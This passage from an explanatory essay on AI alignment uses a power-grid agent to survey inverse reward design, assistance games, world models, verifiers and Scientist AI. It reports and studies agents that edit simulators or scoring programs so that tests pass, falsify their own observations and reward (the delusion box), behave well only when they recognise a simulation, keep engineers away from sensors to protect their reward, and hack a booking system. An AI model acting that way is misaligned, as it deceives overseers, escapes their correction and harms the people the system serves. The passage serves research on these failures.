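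Language models have since made much of that consultation easy. In the talk *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, Anca Dragan, who works on AI safety at Google DeepMind, recalls worrying that a robot told to clean a room would fail to spare an elaborate house of cards. Google's model Gemini can now predict that the owner of the house of cards probably wants to keep it. But developers train the system with a reward model, rather than training it to maximise what it predicts people want. The reward model is a second model that learns from human feedback to predict which behaviour people will approve of.

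The system's own judgement could replace the reward model only if that judgement were stable. In one of Dragan's examples, a model was asked about a plan to make people falsely believe they were happy. It rejected the plan when asked for an explanation but endorsed it when asked only for yes or no. A utility company can still use such a model to list what its outage count leaves out, and have engineers check the list.

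### The written objective as evidence

Lists still miss things, so a system also needs a way to notice where its objective may be silent by accident. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat the written objective as evidence about what the designer wants. The system observes that objective and the cases the designer had in mind. It infers a probability for each candidate for the true objective, on the assumption that the designer wrote something that works well in those cases:

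P(written objective | true weights w) ∝ exp(β × w·φ)

Here φ lists the totals, such as the number of outages, that result when a system pursues the written objective in the design cases. The weights w give the true value of each unit, so w·φ is the true value of the resulting behaviour. A higher β means a more competent designer. Bayes' rule then gives

P(w | written objective) ∝ P(w) × exp(β × w·φ) / Z(w)

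where Z(w) adds up the same exponential over every objective the designer could have written.

Suppose the grid agent's objective charges $10,000 per outage and $1,000 per crew call-out. In the design cases, this objective leads to 8 call-outs and 2 outages. The designer's only alternative was an objective that leads to no call-outs and 6 outages. The agent initially thinks the true cost of a call-out is equally likely to be $1,000 or $9,000. At $1,000, sending crews costs $28,000 and not sending them costs $60,000, so the designer chose well. At $9,000, sending crews costs $92,000 and not sending them still costs $60,000, so the designer chose badly. With β at 0.1 per thousand dollars, the agent becomes 96% confident that the true cost is $1,000.

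The strict thresholds kept every line from overheating in the design cases. The formula therefore multiplies the true harm of an hour of overheating by zero for both objectives, and the harm cancels out. The agent remains exactly as unsure about that harm as it was before, even if the designer gave overheating a weight of zero.

Now the agent considers loosening the thresholds, which would prevent 4 outages but produce 20 hours of overheating. It thinks three costs per hour equally likely:

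| True cost of an hour of overheating | Gain from loosening the thresholds |
|---|---|
| $0 | $40,000 |
| $1,000 | $20,000 |
| $4,000 | −$40,000 |

An agent that takes its objective literally expects to gain $40,000 by loosening the thresholds. One that averages over the three costs expects to gain about $6,700 and loosens them too. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have the system plan for the worst of the candidate weights, and an agent that plans this way leaves the thresholds alone. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes a related rule that favours actions whose value varies little between the candidates.

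The original experiments used a simulated robot on maps of dirt and grass. The designer's map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, but the test maps also contained 5% lava, which the designer had forgotten. Robots that planned cautiously with inverse reward design ran into lava less often than those that took the objective literally, even when they had no label for lava and saw only 50 numbers describing each square. Both kinds of robot did worse when a classifier first sorted every square into one of the known types. The classifier sometimes mistook lava for the target, which hurt the literal robots, and losing the raw numbers made it harder for inverse reward design to work out where the objective was uncertain. For the grid, this suggests giving the agent raw temperature readings and not just a label such as "normal" or "tripped".

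A worst-case planner's caution also makes it avoid unfamiliar good things. It may avoid a new battery that would halve the number of outages just as it avoids an overheating line. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will be key. The method also needs a world model that predicts overheating, and its candidate objectives must include the right one or something close to it.

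### The world as people left it

People also reveal what they want by how they arrange their surroundings. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) describes a robot whose owner, Alice, sends it across a room without mentioning the vase in the way. Alice has been walking around the room for some time and the vase is still intact, so she probably cares about it. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) points out that a pristine carpet beside a paved path is similar evidence.

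The robot observes only the state of the world when it starts work. For each possible set of preferences, its algorithm works out how Alice might have acted over some number of past steps, and how likely those actions were to produce that state. It assumes that she acts almost at random when little is at stake and nearly always chooses the best action when a lot is at stake. The algorithm picks the preferences that make the observed state most likely, and the robot pursues a weighted sum of those preferences and its instructions.

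In small simulated worlds, the robot avoided the vase and could also infer tasks it had not been given. In one test, the instruction mentioned only a door, but the room contained a running toy train and only one of its two original batteries. The robot inferred that Alice wanted the train to keep running and delivered the remaining battery. Two rival methods that penalised change failed this test because they counted using the battery as damage.

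The method failed when the vase stood far from any route Alice would have taken. The robot could then infer nothing about her wishes from the unbroken vase, and walked through it. The robot did better when it didn't know where Alice had started, because it then considered routes on which she would have had to avoid the vase.

Shah and colleagues gave the robot hand-picked features and full knowledge of how its world worked. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (2021) extends the approach to harder environments by simulating backwards from the observed state, but concedes that information from that state can't completely replace other ways of learning the reward. Some goods also don't come from human effort. People want oxygen in the atmosphere, but the algorithm wouldn't infer this because they didn't put it there.

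The grid's strict thresholds are evidence of this kind. Suppose they have survived ten annual reviews. If the managers placed no value on safety margins, they would have had, say, a 20% chance of loosening the thresholds at each review to reduce outages, and about an 11% chance of leaving them alone all ten times. If they do value the margins, they would always have left the thresholds alone. An agent that starts with even odds should now be 90% confident that the managers value the margins, though nobody wrote that down.

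But with this method, the agent learns only what the managers wanted. If they routed a noisy line past a poor district, the line's position is evidence that they found the noise acceptable, not that the residents did. Used alone, the method improves direct alignment but can carry old externalities into the new objective.

### Learning while helping

An assistance game lets the system keep learning after it starts work. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) uses a version in which a person and an assistant act in the same environment and receive the same reward, but only the person knows what the reward depends on. The assistant infers the goal from what the person does, using a model of how people with a given goal behave. Because its reward depends on the real goal and not on the person's rating, it gains nothing by deceiving them. Under some conditions, its uncertainty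 about the goal also gives it a reason to let people switch it off, which researchers study as the off-switch game.

Earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals. Laidlaw and colleagues built one in a Minecraft-like world with more than 10^400 possible goals, each a different house. They tested assistants with a simulated builder on houses that were not in the training data. The builder working alone completed 71% of a house on average and used 200 actions to place or break blocks. With an assistant trained by their method, AssistanceZero, the pair completed 80% and the builder used 158 actions. With the best assistant trained by PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, the pair completed 74% and the builder used 191.

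The new assistant also learned from corrections. When it built the walls too high and the person broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the rest itself.

Assistants that use language can also ask questions, so they need a rule for when a question is worth the interruption. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) has the assistant ask when the expected improvement in the result exceeds the cost of asking. Suppose the grid agent could ask an engineer who knows the true cost of overheating. The agent would loosen the thresholds if the answer was $0 or $1,000 an hour and leave them alone if it was $4,000, for an average gain of $20,000. Without asking, the best gain it can expect is about $6,700. The question is therefore worth asking if it costs less than the difference of about $13,300, which would pay for a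 lot of an engineer's time.

On a benchmark of household tasks, their assistant satisfied 56–59% of users' preferences, compared with 44% for a model fine-tuned to ask clarifying questions, while asking about a fifth as many questions. It also beat an assistant that always asked, by around 6 percentage points. When users could easily correct a wrong answer, the method often assigned no benefit to asking first. That result should not be applied to the grid, where a correction may arrive after the line has burned out, so the designer must include irreversible harm among the downsides of acting.

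Language models don't follow such a rule reliably on their own. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that ordinary reasoning agents asked for fewer clarifications as they put more effort into reasoning. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) found that three models given ambiguous instructions for placing pieces asked more often when they were less certain which piece the user meant. But their uncertainty predicted their mistakes too weakly to be a reliable signal for when to ask.

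### When the model of people is wrong

Each of these methods infers what people want from what they do, so a false belief about how people behave can make a system confidently wrong. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) explains that in an assistance game, what the robot should conclude from an action depends on the person's entire way of acting, including what they would have done in other circumstances.

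In the example of the ten threshold reviews, the agent was 90% confident only because it assumed that the managers considered the thresholds every year. If nobody looked at them, their survival is no evidence, and the agent's confidence should have stayed at 50%. Dragan gives an example in which this error does harm. A user asks for a table at a full restaurant, and the AI hacks the booking system and replaces someone else's name with the user's. The user sees only the reservation and gives a thumbs-up. An AI that assumes people know everything about what they are rating would conclude that this user approves of hacking.

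A designer can allow for such errors in the model of people. If the agent assigns a 50% probability to the reviews never having covered the thresholds, its confidence falls from 90% to about 64%, and it has more reason to ask. This works only for errors that somebody has thought of. Learning the model of people from real behaviour can catch others, and an imperfect model can be good enough. Laidlaw and colleagues' assistant significantly reduced the number of actions that real participants needed, and the participants rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human assistant.

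That is encouraging evidence for tasks in which people can see the result and easily undo mistakes, such as a misplaced block. The 2026 results on asking questions are weaker evidence because a language model played the user. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues gave the assistant a different model of the user from the one that played the user in the test, but the two language models may still misjudge people in the same ways.

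### Several objectives, or one that changes

Developers can also train several reward models on the same human ratings and combine them conservatively, for instance by giving each action the lowest score that any model assigns. This resembles worst-case planning in inverse reward design. Combining the models helps if they make different mistakes, but if none of the ratings covered an overheating line, all the models may wrongly approve of one. Inverse reward design is designed to keep the weight on overheating uncertain, whereas an ensemble registers uncertainty only if its models happen to disagree. Neth makes the related objection that even a set of proxies can miss a feature that nobody can measure.

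The designer can also change the proxy as the world changes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell do this using what they call a feature's sensitivity, the utility it adds per unit of the resources it uses. At each step, the designer puts the most and least sensitive features into the proxy, and the system holds all the others constant. Under certain conditions on utility and resources, including compactness, the process converges on the best possible state.

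The recommender described earlier starts with ad revenue and engagement quality at 1, and diversity and well-being at 7, for a total of 16. Scarce features are the most sensitive there. The designer first lets the system trade diversity for ad revenue while holding the other two constant. Both end at 5, and the total rises to 18. The designer then lets it trade well-being for engagement quality in the same way, and the total reaches 20, the highest possible. With a fixed proxy of ad revenue and engagement quality, the total ended at 14.

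Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give a weaker guarantee for systems that can't hold the other features constant. The proxy must contain the features that currently matter most, and the system must not waste resources. Utility rises as long as the state stays close to where it was when the designer last chose the proxy, so the system must not change the world faster than people can react. If a proxy is reliable only for threshold changes of up to 2% and the utility company reviews it monthly, the system must not move the thresholds by more than 2% a month.

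Neth objects that this procedure assumes away the original difficulty. In the recommender example, the second step adds community well-being to the proxy, but designers had left it out because they could hardly measure it. Calculating sensitivities also requires knowing true utility, and a system can't easily hold something constant if nobody can measure it.

The objection is sound, though a feature that nobody has named may still be detectable. Overheating shows up in temperature readings, and a cautious planner can avoid unfamiliar readings without interpreting them. An engineer may also be able to answer a question about something no instrument records. But if neither sensors nor people register a feature, these methods cannot find it.

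Neth suggests a less demanding procedure, in which people pursue the best proxy they have, stop when things seem to be getting worse overall, and then look for a better one. They need to know only whether true utility is rising or falling. But that can be hard to tell when other causes also affect utility or when the harm is delayed. On the grid, looser thresholds could gradually damage the lines while customers enjoyed better service until the blackout.

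## Widening the system's model of the world

A natural way to close a model gap is to widen the model until it covers the lines, the neighbours and the chain of events behind a blackout. A wider model doesn't ensure that the system will take all of these into account, because a prediction affects the plan only if the objective gives some weight to the thing predicted.

*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* describes a world model in terms of states, observations and dynamics. On the grid, the state includes the true temperature of every line. The agent never sees the state directly, only observations such as readings from imperfect sensors. The dynamics give the probability of each next state, given the current state and the agent's action. Because the state is hidden, the agent keeps a belief, a probability for each possible state, and updates it with every reading. *Quo Vadis, World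 Modeling?* (2026) points out that a model lets an agent test an action before taking it, which matters when mistakes are expensive or impossible to undo.

Suppose one line in ten is running hot. The agent considers raising the shutdown threshold on one line, which would save $100,000 in outages. If the line is hot, raising the threshold gives it a 10% chance of failing, at a cost of $5 million. Before looking at the sensor, the agent expects to lose 0.1 × 0.1 × $5 million, or $50,000, so it would raise the threshold. It then sees a high reading, which the sensor gives for 90% of hot lines and 20% of cool ones. The probability that the line is hot rises to one in three, the expected loss rises to about $167,000, and the agent leaves the threshold alone.

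If the model wrongly put the 10% chance of failure at zero, no sensor reading would make any difference. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* warns that a fixed training set may never include the most important events, such as rare faults.

### What a capable agent has already learned

A system's model of the world can widen without anyone planning it. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned to predict its environment, even if its designers never gave it an explicit model.

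The theorem describes an agent by two numbers. One is n, the largest number of sub-goals that it can handle in sequence. The other is δ, its failure rate: on every goal of that size, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times that of the best possible agent. Anyone who can query the agent's policy can then work out the probability P that an action in one state leads to another, with an error of at most

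√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The method relies on either-or goals. For example, the grid agent could be told to reconnect a tripped line 99 times and to choose whether to aim for the line staying up at most r times or more than r times. When r is small, a perfect agent aims for "more than r". It switches to "at most r" once r reaches the median number of successes. If it switches at 30, we can infer that the line stays up after about 30% of reconnections, without asking the agent for a forecast.

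Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to them. The method still recovered the environment's dynamics with a low average error, which shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

For the grid, the weak point is rare events. With n = 201 and δ = 0.1, the bound limits the error on a 10% probability to about 3 percentage points. For a one-in-a-thousand cascade, it allows an error of about 3.3 in a thousand, so the agent could treat the cascade as impossible and still satisfy the theorem. The allowed error falls below the cascade's probability only when n exceeds about 2,200.

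The theorem also leaves open what an agent knows about things its goals don't involve. Estimating how often a power line stays in service requires giving the agent goals about that line, and the guarantee covers only agents that are competent at such goals. An agent that can handle only goals about outages might know nothing about the fish in the river that cools the power station. Richens and colleagues prove separately that agents whose goals concern only the next step need no model. They also assume that the agent can observe the whole state, which no grid operator can. Finally, they show that the policy contains a model, but not that the agent uses it to plan.

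Even so, the result suggests that ordinary gaps in agents' models of the world will shrink as the agents become more capable. That makes it more urgent to decide what to do with those models, and two research programmes have detailed proposals.

### Proving that a plan is safe

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues want AI systems to come with a quantitative safety guarantee, as aircraft and nuclear plants do. Their approach combines a world model, a safety specification that mathematically describes acceptable effects, and a verifier that checks whether the system meets the specification according to the world model.

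A utility might specify that the yearly probability of a cascading blackout must stay below one in 10,000. When the agent proposes new thresholds, the verifier searches for a proof that the grid would meet this limit under every pattern of weather and demand that the model allows. The new thresholds replace the old ones only if the verifier finds such a proof. The agent can remain a black box, because the guarantee applies to its proposals. Dalrymple and colleagues also require a specification that the system can satisfy completely, so that it then gains nothing by optimising further.

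World models can be graded by how much safety each would provide if it worked. A trained black-box simulator ranks near the bottom. Causal models that human experts have fully audited rank higher, and models proved to be sound abstractions of physical law rank higher still. One system can mix these grades. For a power grid, it could use physics for the transformers and a weaker model for the customers. Nobody can predict customers precisely, so the model can list a set of possible behaviours, and the verifier must then check the plan against each one. More generally, the model should err on the side of including too many possible effects.

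The world may be too complex for such a model. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the model can include its own uncertainty. Under their rule, if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan proved safe over n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. For hourly decisions over a year, an ε of one in 100,000 gives a lower bound of about 92%. An ε of one in 10,000 gives only about 42%, so the guarantee is of little use unless the model is very accurate.

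They also argue that if an AI can reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans, someone must be able to model its world accurately. That is plausible, but the dangerous system's model might be more accurate than the verifier's. Extracting the agent's model, as Richens and colleagues suggest, would help more with common events than with rare ones. Finally, Dalrymple and colleagues rightly point out that every safety method rests on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. But some methods need much weaker assumptions. For example, someone who can switch the agent off has to trust that the switch works, but doesn't have to trust a forecast of everything that might follow from a new threshold.

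Building the models is still the main obstacle. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes world models with formal guarantees in its research agenda but says they are challenging to build. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn a predictive model together with a symbolic abstraction of it. A verifier can then work on the abstraction while researchers measure how far it departs from the predictive model.

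The largest practical test, the Safeguarded AI programme run by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), has changed direction. It launched in 2024, partly to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper". David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that frontier models were improving so fast that specialised machine-learning research had become much less valuable to the programme. His successor, Ammann, reported in *Safeguarded AI* in May 2026 that £18 million had moved from that research to modelling and verification tools. She also judged that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

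The programme runs until the end of 2027 and will start with cybersecurity, a sensible place to begin because engineers can describe a program exactly. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall for connections that power grids and water systems now route over the internet. Ammann acknowledges that a direct proof that a neural network keeps a power grid stable may be out of reach, so the programme is also pursuing certificates, mathematical objects that are hard to find but easy to check. As AI makes proofs easier to produce, she expects trust to depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions behind them. If a model assumes that hot lines never fail, even a flawless proof about that model would support the wrong thresholds.

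### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wants to separate prediction from action. His Scientist AI explains and forecasts but has no goals, and other systems can consult it before they act. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reports that he launched LawZero, an organisation to develop it, in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers. Canada and Germany committed up to $300 million more in September 2026, according to *ALL IN 2026* (Fortin, 2026).

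*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-stage procedure. The developers first label the training data to separate claims people made from facts. "The line is safe" in an engineer's email becomes "the engineer wrote that the line is safe", while direct measurements and proofs count as facts. The system separately estimates the probability that the line is safe. This labelling is meant to stop the system from simply imitating people, including their goals and their lies.

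Next, the developers train a Predictor to approximate the probabilities that an ideal Bayesian reasoner would assign after seeing the data. The Predictor can answer immediately or work through intermediate statements, which people can inspect.

In the last stage, ordinary code called a scaffold controls how the system uses the answers. As a guardrail, it uses the Predictor to estimate how much an action would increase the log-odds of some harm, compared with doing nothing. Suppose the yearly chance of a blackout is 1% under the current thresholds and 5% under looser ones. Loosening them increases the log-odds by about 1.65, so a guardrail with a limit of 1 would block the change. It would allow a change that raised the chance to only 2%, an increase of about 0.7 in the log-odds.

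The training must also be "consequence-invariant", which means that it never rewards a prediction for what happens after someone uses it. If developers rewarded a forecaster whenever its blackout warnings came true, it could earn a higher score by issuing warnings that cause panic and bring about blackouts. To avoid this, Bengio and colleagues train on a fixed dataset. Later events can enter a new dataset for a new training run, but nobody may use them to choose between versions of the current Predictor.

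Their main theorem concerns the chance that training nevertheless produces a dangerous Predictor:

chance of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of untrained Predictors that are dangerous at any one level of fit to the data. C is the most that training can increase that share. Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated errors, each hiding part of the same plan. They expect C to be small because nothing in training rewards the harm.

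The argument depends on those two estimates, and neither has been measured. A single false belief can also produce the same error repeatedly. If nothing in the data indicates that hot lines can fail, an honest Predictor may wrongly approve one threshold change after another. Bengio and colleagues exclude honest mistakes of this kind from the theorem, and leave open whether the data contain enough information to recognise such hazards. Scientist AI therefore addresses hidden goals in the Predictor much more directly than it addresses model gaps.

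Much of the system also remains to be built. The 2026 paper lists requirements for the labelling stage but gives no finished algorithm. The paper also concedes that the Predictor might have internal beliefs it can't put into words.

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) argues that a Scientist AI used as a guardrail cannot reliably block every harmful prompt to a more powerful agent. It also argues that if the Scientist AI were as capable as the agent, there would be little reason to use the untrusted agent. The second argument is not decisive, because the agent might still be faster or better at acting. The first is a good reason not to rely on the guardrail alone, and *AI Safety* (2026) recommends combining it with partly independent controls.

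### Plans that work only in the model

Any planner that searches for the best predicted result will tend to choose an option its model overrates. Suppose the agent compares 10 threshold settings that are all equally good in reality, and its estimate of each has a random error with a standard deviation of $1 million. On average, the best-looking setting will appear about $1.5 million better than it is. With 1,000 settings the exaggeration grows to about $3.2 million, and with a million settings to about $4.9 million, even though the model is no less accurate.

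This failure makes results fall short of the forecasts, and the shortfall grows as the agent considers more options. Random errors like these cause only this shortfall, but errors concentrated in untested conditions can do harm, as in the extremal variant of Goodhart's law. The usual remedy is to plan with a range of models instead of one, and to reject actions that look good only in some of them. *Quo Vadis, World Modeling?* notes that a confidently wrong model can be worse than having no model.

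A policy may also learn to distinguish the model from the real world. Dalrymple, writing online as davidad (2022), proposed in *Reframing inner alignment* that a policy be scored on everything it might do in a formal model of the world, including in rare situations. Erik Jenner objected that the model might be good enough for most purposes but still differ from reality in ways a policy could detect. The policy could then behave well whenever it recognised the model and do terrible things once deployed.

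davidad replied that the risk should be limited by the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the model and the world give to any event. If that distance is 1%, a plan that never causes a disaster in the model should have at most a 1% chance of causing one in reality.

The reply is correct if the distance covers the whole course of events under the policy, but that distance is hard to keep small. A distance of 1% in each hour can grow to 63% over 100 hours. Irrelevant details can also increase it. If the simulated sensors report temperatures to two decimal places and the real ones to three, a policy can always distinguish the simulation from reality. The distance is then 100% even if the simulated physics is perfect, so the bound guarantees nothing.

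A utility could round every reading before the agent sees it. Rounding conflicts with the earlier advice to give the agent raw data so that it can notice unfamiliar conditions, and no amount of rounding serves both purposes perfectly. Engineers can test whether the agent is responding to the data's format by feeding it the same events in the simulator's format and in the live format, then checking whether its decisions change.

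### A model with the system missing

Even an accurate model of the grid can fail if it leaves out the agent. An agent that doesn't represent its own computers might save money by cutting power to the building that houses them. More often, the model leaves out how other people respond to what the system does. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles safely. That record may stop being a good guide to its future safety if human drivers get used to such cars and drive more aggressively around them.

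Forecasts can have the same effect. Suppose the agent publishes a probability f that the grid will be overloaded this evening, and customers respond by using less power, so that the true probability becomes 0.6 − 0.5f. A model that leaves out the forecast predicts 60%, but publishing that figure lowers the true probability to 30%. The only forecast that remains correct after publication is 40%.

Some forecasts are self-fulfilling. If any warning above 50% leads everyone to charge their batteries at once, the true probability might be 80% after such a warning and 10% otherwise. Forecasts of 80% and 10% would both be accurate, but customers would much prefer the second. Bengio and colleagues have the Predictor treat its published answer as an action and estimate its consequences. The scaffold then chooses among the consistent forecasts using written rules that people can audit. *Unbiased Canonical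 Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) notes that this moves the problem of multiple answers from the Predictor to the scaffold. That seems the right place for it, since choosing between 10% and 80% affects what will happen to the grid.

An assessor can check whether a model accounts for the effects of publishing its forecasts by keeping some of them sealed. If the sealed forecasts are accurate while the published ones are consistently wrong, the model is missing those effects.

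### A better model of the wrong target

An AI system's ignorance sometimes protects people from a bad objective. Suppose the grid agent earns one point for every $1 million a year it cuts from outage costs, and 10 points if its code passes the simulation tests. Repairing faulty relays saves $3 million and passes the tests, for 13 points. Loosening the thresholds saves $8 million but fails the tests, for 8 points, and creates a 5% yearly chance of a $2 billion blackout. An agent that doesn't know it can edit the simulator will repair the relays, but one that does can loosen the thresholds, make the tests pass, and earn 18 points.

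At first, its model doesn't include the simulator's source code, so it predicts that editing the file will have no effect on the tests. Then the utility gives it a wider model that includes the code:

| Plan | Predicted score, narrow model | Predicted score, wider model | True value per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair the relays | 13 | 13 | +$3 million |
| Loosen the thresholds | 8 | 8 | −$92 million |
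| Loosen the thresholds and edit the simulator | 8 | 18 | −$92 million |

Widening the model leads the agent to edit the simulator instead of repairing the relays. Its objective hasn't changed and its predictions have become more accurate, but customers are $95 million a year worse off. The warning sign is a jump in the score after the model improves, with no matching improvement in anything the agent cannot influence.

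The utility would probably struggle to keep the agent ignorant of the code, because the agent's job is to maintain software, and the result by Richens and colleagues suggests that competence at a wide range of such tasks brings knowledge of how the software behaves. A better fix is to subtract the expected damage from the score. If the model predicts the cascade, the third plan then scores −82 and the agent goes back to repairing relays. This works only if the objective refers to actual damage to the grid, not the damage the simulator reports. A designer should therefore correct the objective before widening the model, or at least at the same time.

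### Whether any model can be wide enough

Proponents of an argument known as substrate needs convergence are much more pessimistic, and conclude that nobody should build a powerful AI system. They argue that such a system would consist of a vast number of parts, which would affect their surroundings in too many ways to measure. Monitoring one part takes several others, which have side effects of their own. It also takes time, and some effects will spread before anyone can correct them. Parts whose side effects happen to help them survive and multiply will become more common, whatever the system's official goals. Over a long period, this selection would push the world towards conditions that suit machines, which tolerate a much wider range of temperatures and pressures than people do. Proponents think no control system could counteract this selection forever.

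The premise that no finite model can track every effect is sound, but safety may not require tracking every effect. A fuse protects a circuit from too much current without identifying the appliance responsible. Similarly, Dalrymple and colleagues want a model to overestimate the range of possible effects, so that a verifier can show that all of them stay within a limit. The pessimistic conclusion follows only if people need more control than any system could provide. Its proponents assert this, but they have not measured how much control people need or how much a system could provide.

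Safety bounds weaken over time. With an error probability of one in 100,000 per hour, the guaranteed chance of avoiding an error falls from 92% over one year to less than 0.02% over a century. The proof then no longer rules out disaster, though it doesn't show that disaster is nearly certain. Bounds are therefore useful for limited periods, after which people have to compare the model with the world again and correct it. They would offer little assurance about a system that nobody could correct.

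### Predicting a system from the outside

A regulator may have a record of an agent's behaviour but no access to its internal model. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask how much one can infer from such a record about the agent's decisions in new conditions. They assume that the agent chooses whatever its model of causes and effects predicts will work best. They also assume that this model correctly predicts the effect of each decision in the training environment, though it may be wrong elsewhere.

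In one example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, A and B. In the training data, A helps 40% of patients and B helps 60%. The AI then treats people who also take a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at a level that 40% of the original patients had naturally. In one model that fits all the data, B now helps 80% of patients and A helps 20%. In another that also fits, A helps 80% and B helps 40%. An observer can't tell which model the AI has learned, so they can't predict which treatment it will choose. From the data, they can conclude only that B's advantage in the AI's model is between −40 and +80 percentage points.

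The agent's choice under a new condition becomes predictable when that condition was already common. For example, a utility might plan to run a line permanently at heavy load and want to know whether the agent will send a repair crew or wait. The utility can add two shares from past cases: the share of cases with a crew in which the load was heavy and the line stayed up, and the share of cases without a crew in which the load was heavy and the line went down. If the total exceeds 1, the agent will not choose to wait.

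If the load was heavy 90% of the time, and under heavy load the line stayed up in 80% of cases with a crew and 30% without, the total is 0.72 + 0.63 = 1.35, and the utility can rule out waiting. If the load was heavy only 40% of the time, the total is 0.60, and the utility cannot rule out anything.

Other gaps in an observer's knowledge make the agent's decisions even harder to predict. Bellot and colleagues prove that if the agent learns that conditions have changed but not how, no amount of past behaviour can rule out any decision. The same is true if the agent may be pursuing a goal with no known relation to the one its designers measured. If the two goals are known to be closely related, past behaviour gives the observer some information, though less than if the goals were identical.

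Extracting a model from the agent's policy doesn't fully avoid these limits. Richens and colleagues note that an agent can plan perfectly in one environment without knowing which of two simultaneous changes causes the other, and that knowledge may be what matters when someone intervenes. But Bellot and colleagues show that an observer can make tighter predictions about an agent whose model is accurate in several environments, including ones where experimenters have fixed some of the conditions. A utility could therefore hold an isolated section of the grid at heavy load and watch what the agent does there before it changes the thresholds anywhere else.

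## Aiming the objective at the world and not at its measurements

An agent can correctly predict a blackout and still plan as if only the instrument readings mattered. Its plans depend on whether its designers defined the objective in terms of the observations the agent receives, the reward signal that a scoring program sends it, or the state of the world as the agent models it.

Suppose the grid agent is in charge of one ageing line. The line's reliability, the share of the time it could carry its full load, is currently 0.2. A sensor measures this figure, and a scoring program passes the reading on to the agent as a reward. The agent can repair the line, alter the sensor or rewrite the scoring program, with these invented results:

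| Action | True reliability | Reading | Reward signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair the line | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Alter the sensor | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Rewrite the scoring program | 0.2 | 0.2 | 5.0 |

An agent that maximises the reading alters the sensor, and one that maximises the reward signal rewrites the program. An agent that maximises the line's predicted reliability repairs the line, because it can foresee that tampering with the sensor or the program wouldn't fix it. All three agents may have the same accurate model, so better forecasts wouldn't change what any of them does.

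An objective over modelled states still fails if the model can't distinguish the line's condition from the sensor's reading. A model trained on data from years when nobody altered the sensor might treat any reading of 1.0 as near proof that the line is sound. Suppose the agent thinks that after it alters the sensor, the line's reliability will be either 1.0, as the reading indicates, or 0.2. If it thinks the reading has more than an 87.5% chance of being right, it expects a reliability above 0.9 and alters the sensor in good faith.

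### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau asked which kinds of agent would choose to falsify their own inputs. Their agents resemble AIXI, a theoretical agent that weighs every computable environment consistent with its experience and that no real computer could run. Ring and Orseau give each agent a delusion box, a program that can change any observation before the agent receives it. The agent writes this program itself as part of each action.

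Suppose an agent has a box that can change what it observes, including its reward. A reinforcement-learning agent sets the box to deliver the highest possible reward, which is 1. An agent whose goal is to observe a certain pattern has the box produce that pattern, and an agent whose goal is to predict its next observation has the box generate something easy to predict. Only an agent that seeks knowledge avoids constant use of the box, because it learns little from observations it wrote itself. A power company would not want that agent either, because the agent can learn a lot from a blackout.

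For the reinforcement-learning agent, Ring and Orseau work out when the switch happens. Let P be the probability the agent gives to the box existing, and r the average reward it earns without using it. Using the box is worth at least P, and not using it is worth at most P × r + (1 − P). The agent therefore starts using the box no later than when

P > 1 / (2 − r)

An agent that honestly earns 0.9 switches to tampering by the time it is about 91% sure that the box exists, and one that earns 0.2 switches by about 56%. A higher honest score delays the tampering, but only a perfect score would rule it out, because the agent can explore until it is sure enough to switch.

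An agent that has falsified its reward can still be dangerous. It only has to overwrite the reward, so it keeps all its other information about the world. Ring and Orseau also consider an environment that can change the agent's code. In a simplified case, the best reinforcement-learning agent behaves exactly like an agent whose only task is to survive, because its reward is already at the maximum and can fall only if something alters its code. A grid agent that had fixed its reading at 1.0 would likewise have a reason to keep engineers away from the sensor.

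These are mostly informal arguments about ideal agents, as Ring and Orseau acknowledge. But current models do tamper with their tests, and a later section covers the evidence.

### Utility computed from a model

Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, replied that designers could avoid the delusion box by defining utility in two steps. The agent first infers a model of its environment from everything it has done and observed, then computes utility from the states in that model. Hibbard compares this to caring about dogs that are out of sight. A person who is content because they believe the dogs are resting in the kitchen stays content while watching a film, even though they are seeing and hearing other things.

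Since the agent can't see the hidden states directly, it averages over them:

u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) × u(h, z)

Here h is the history of actions and observations, q is the learned model, and z is one possible history of the model's hidden states.

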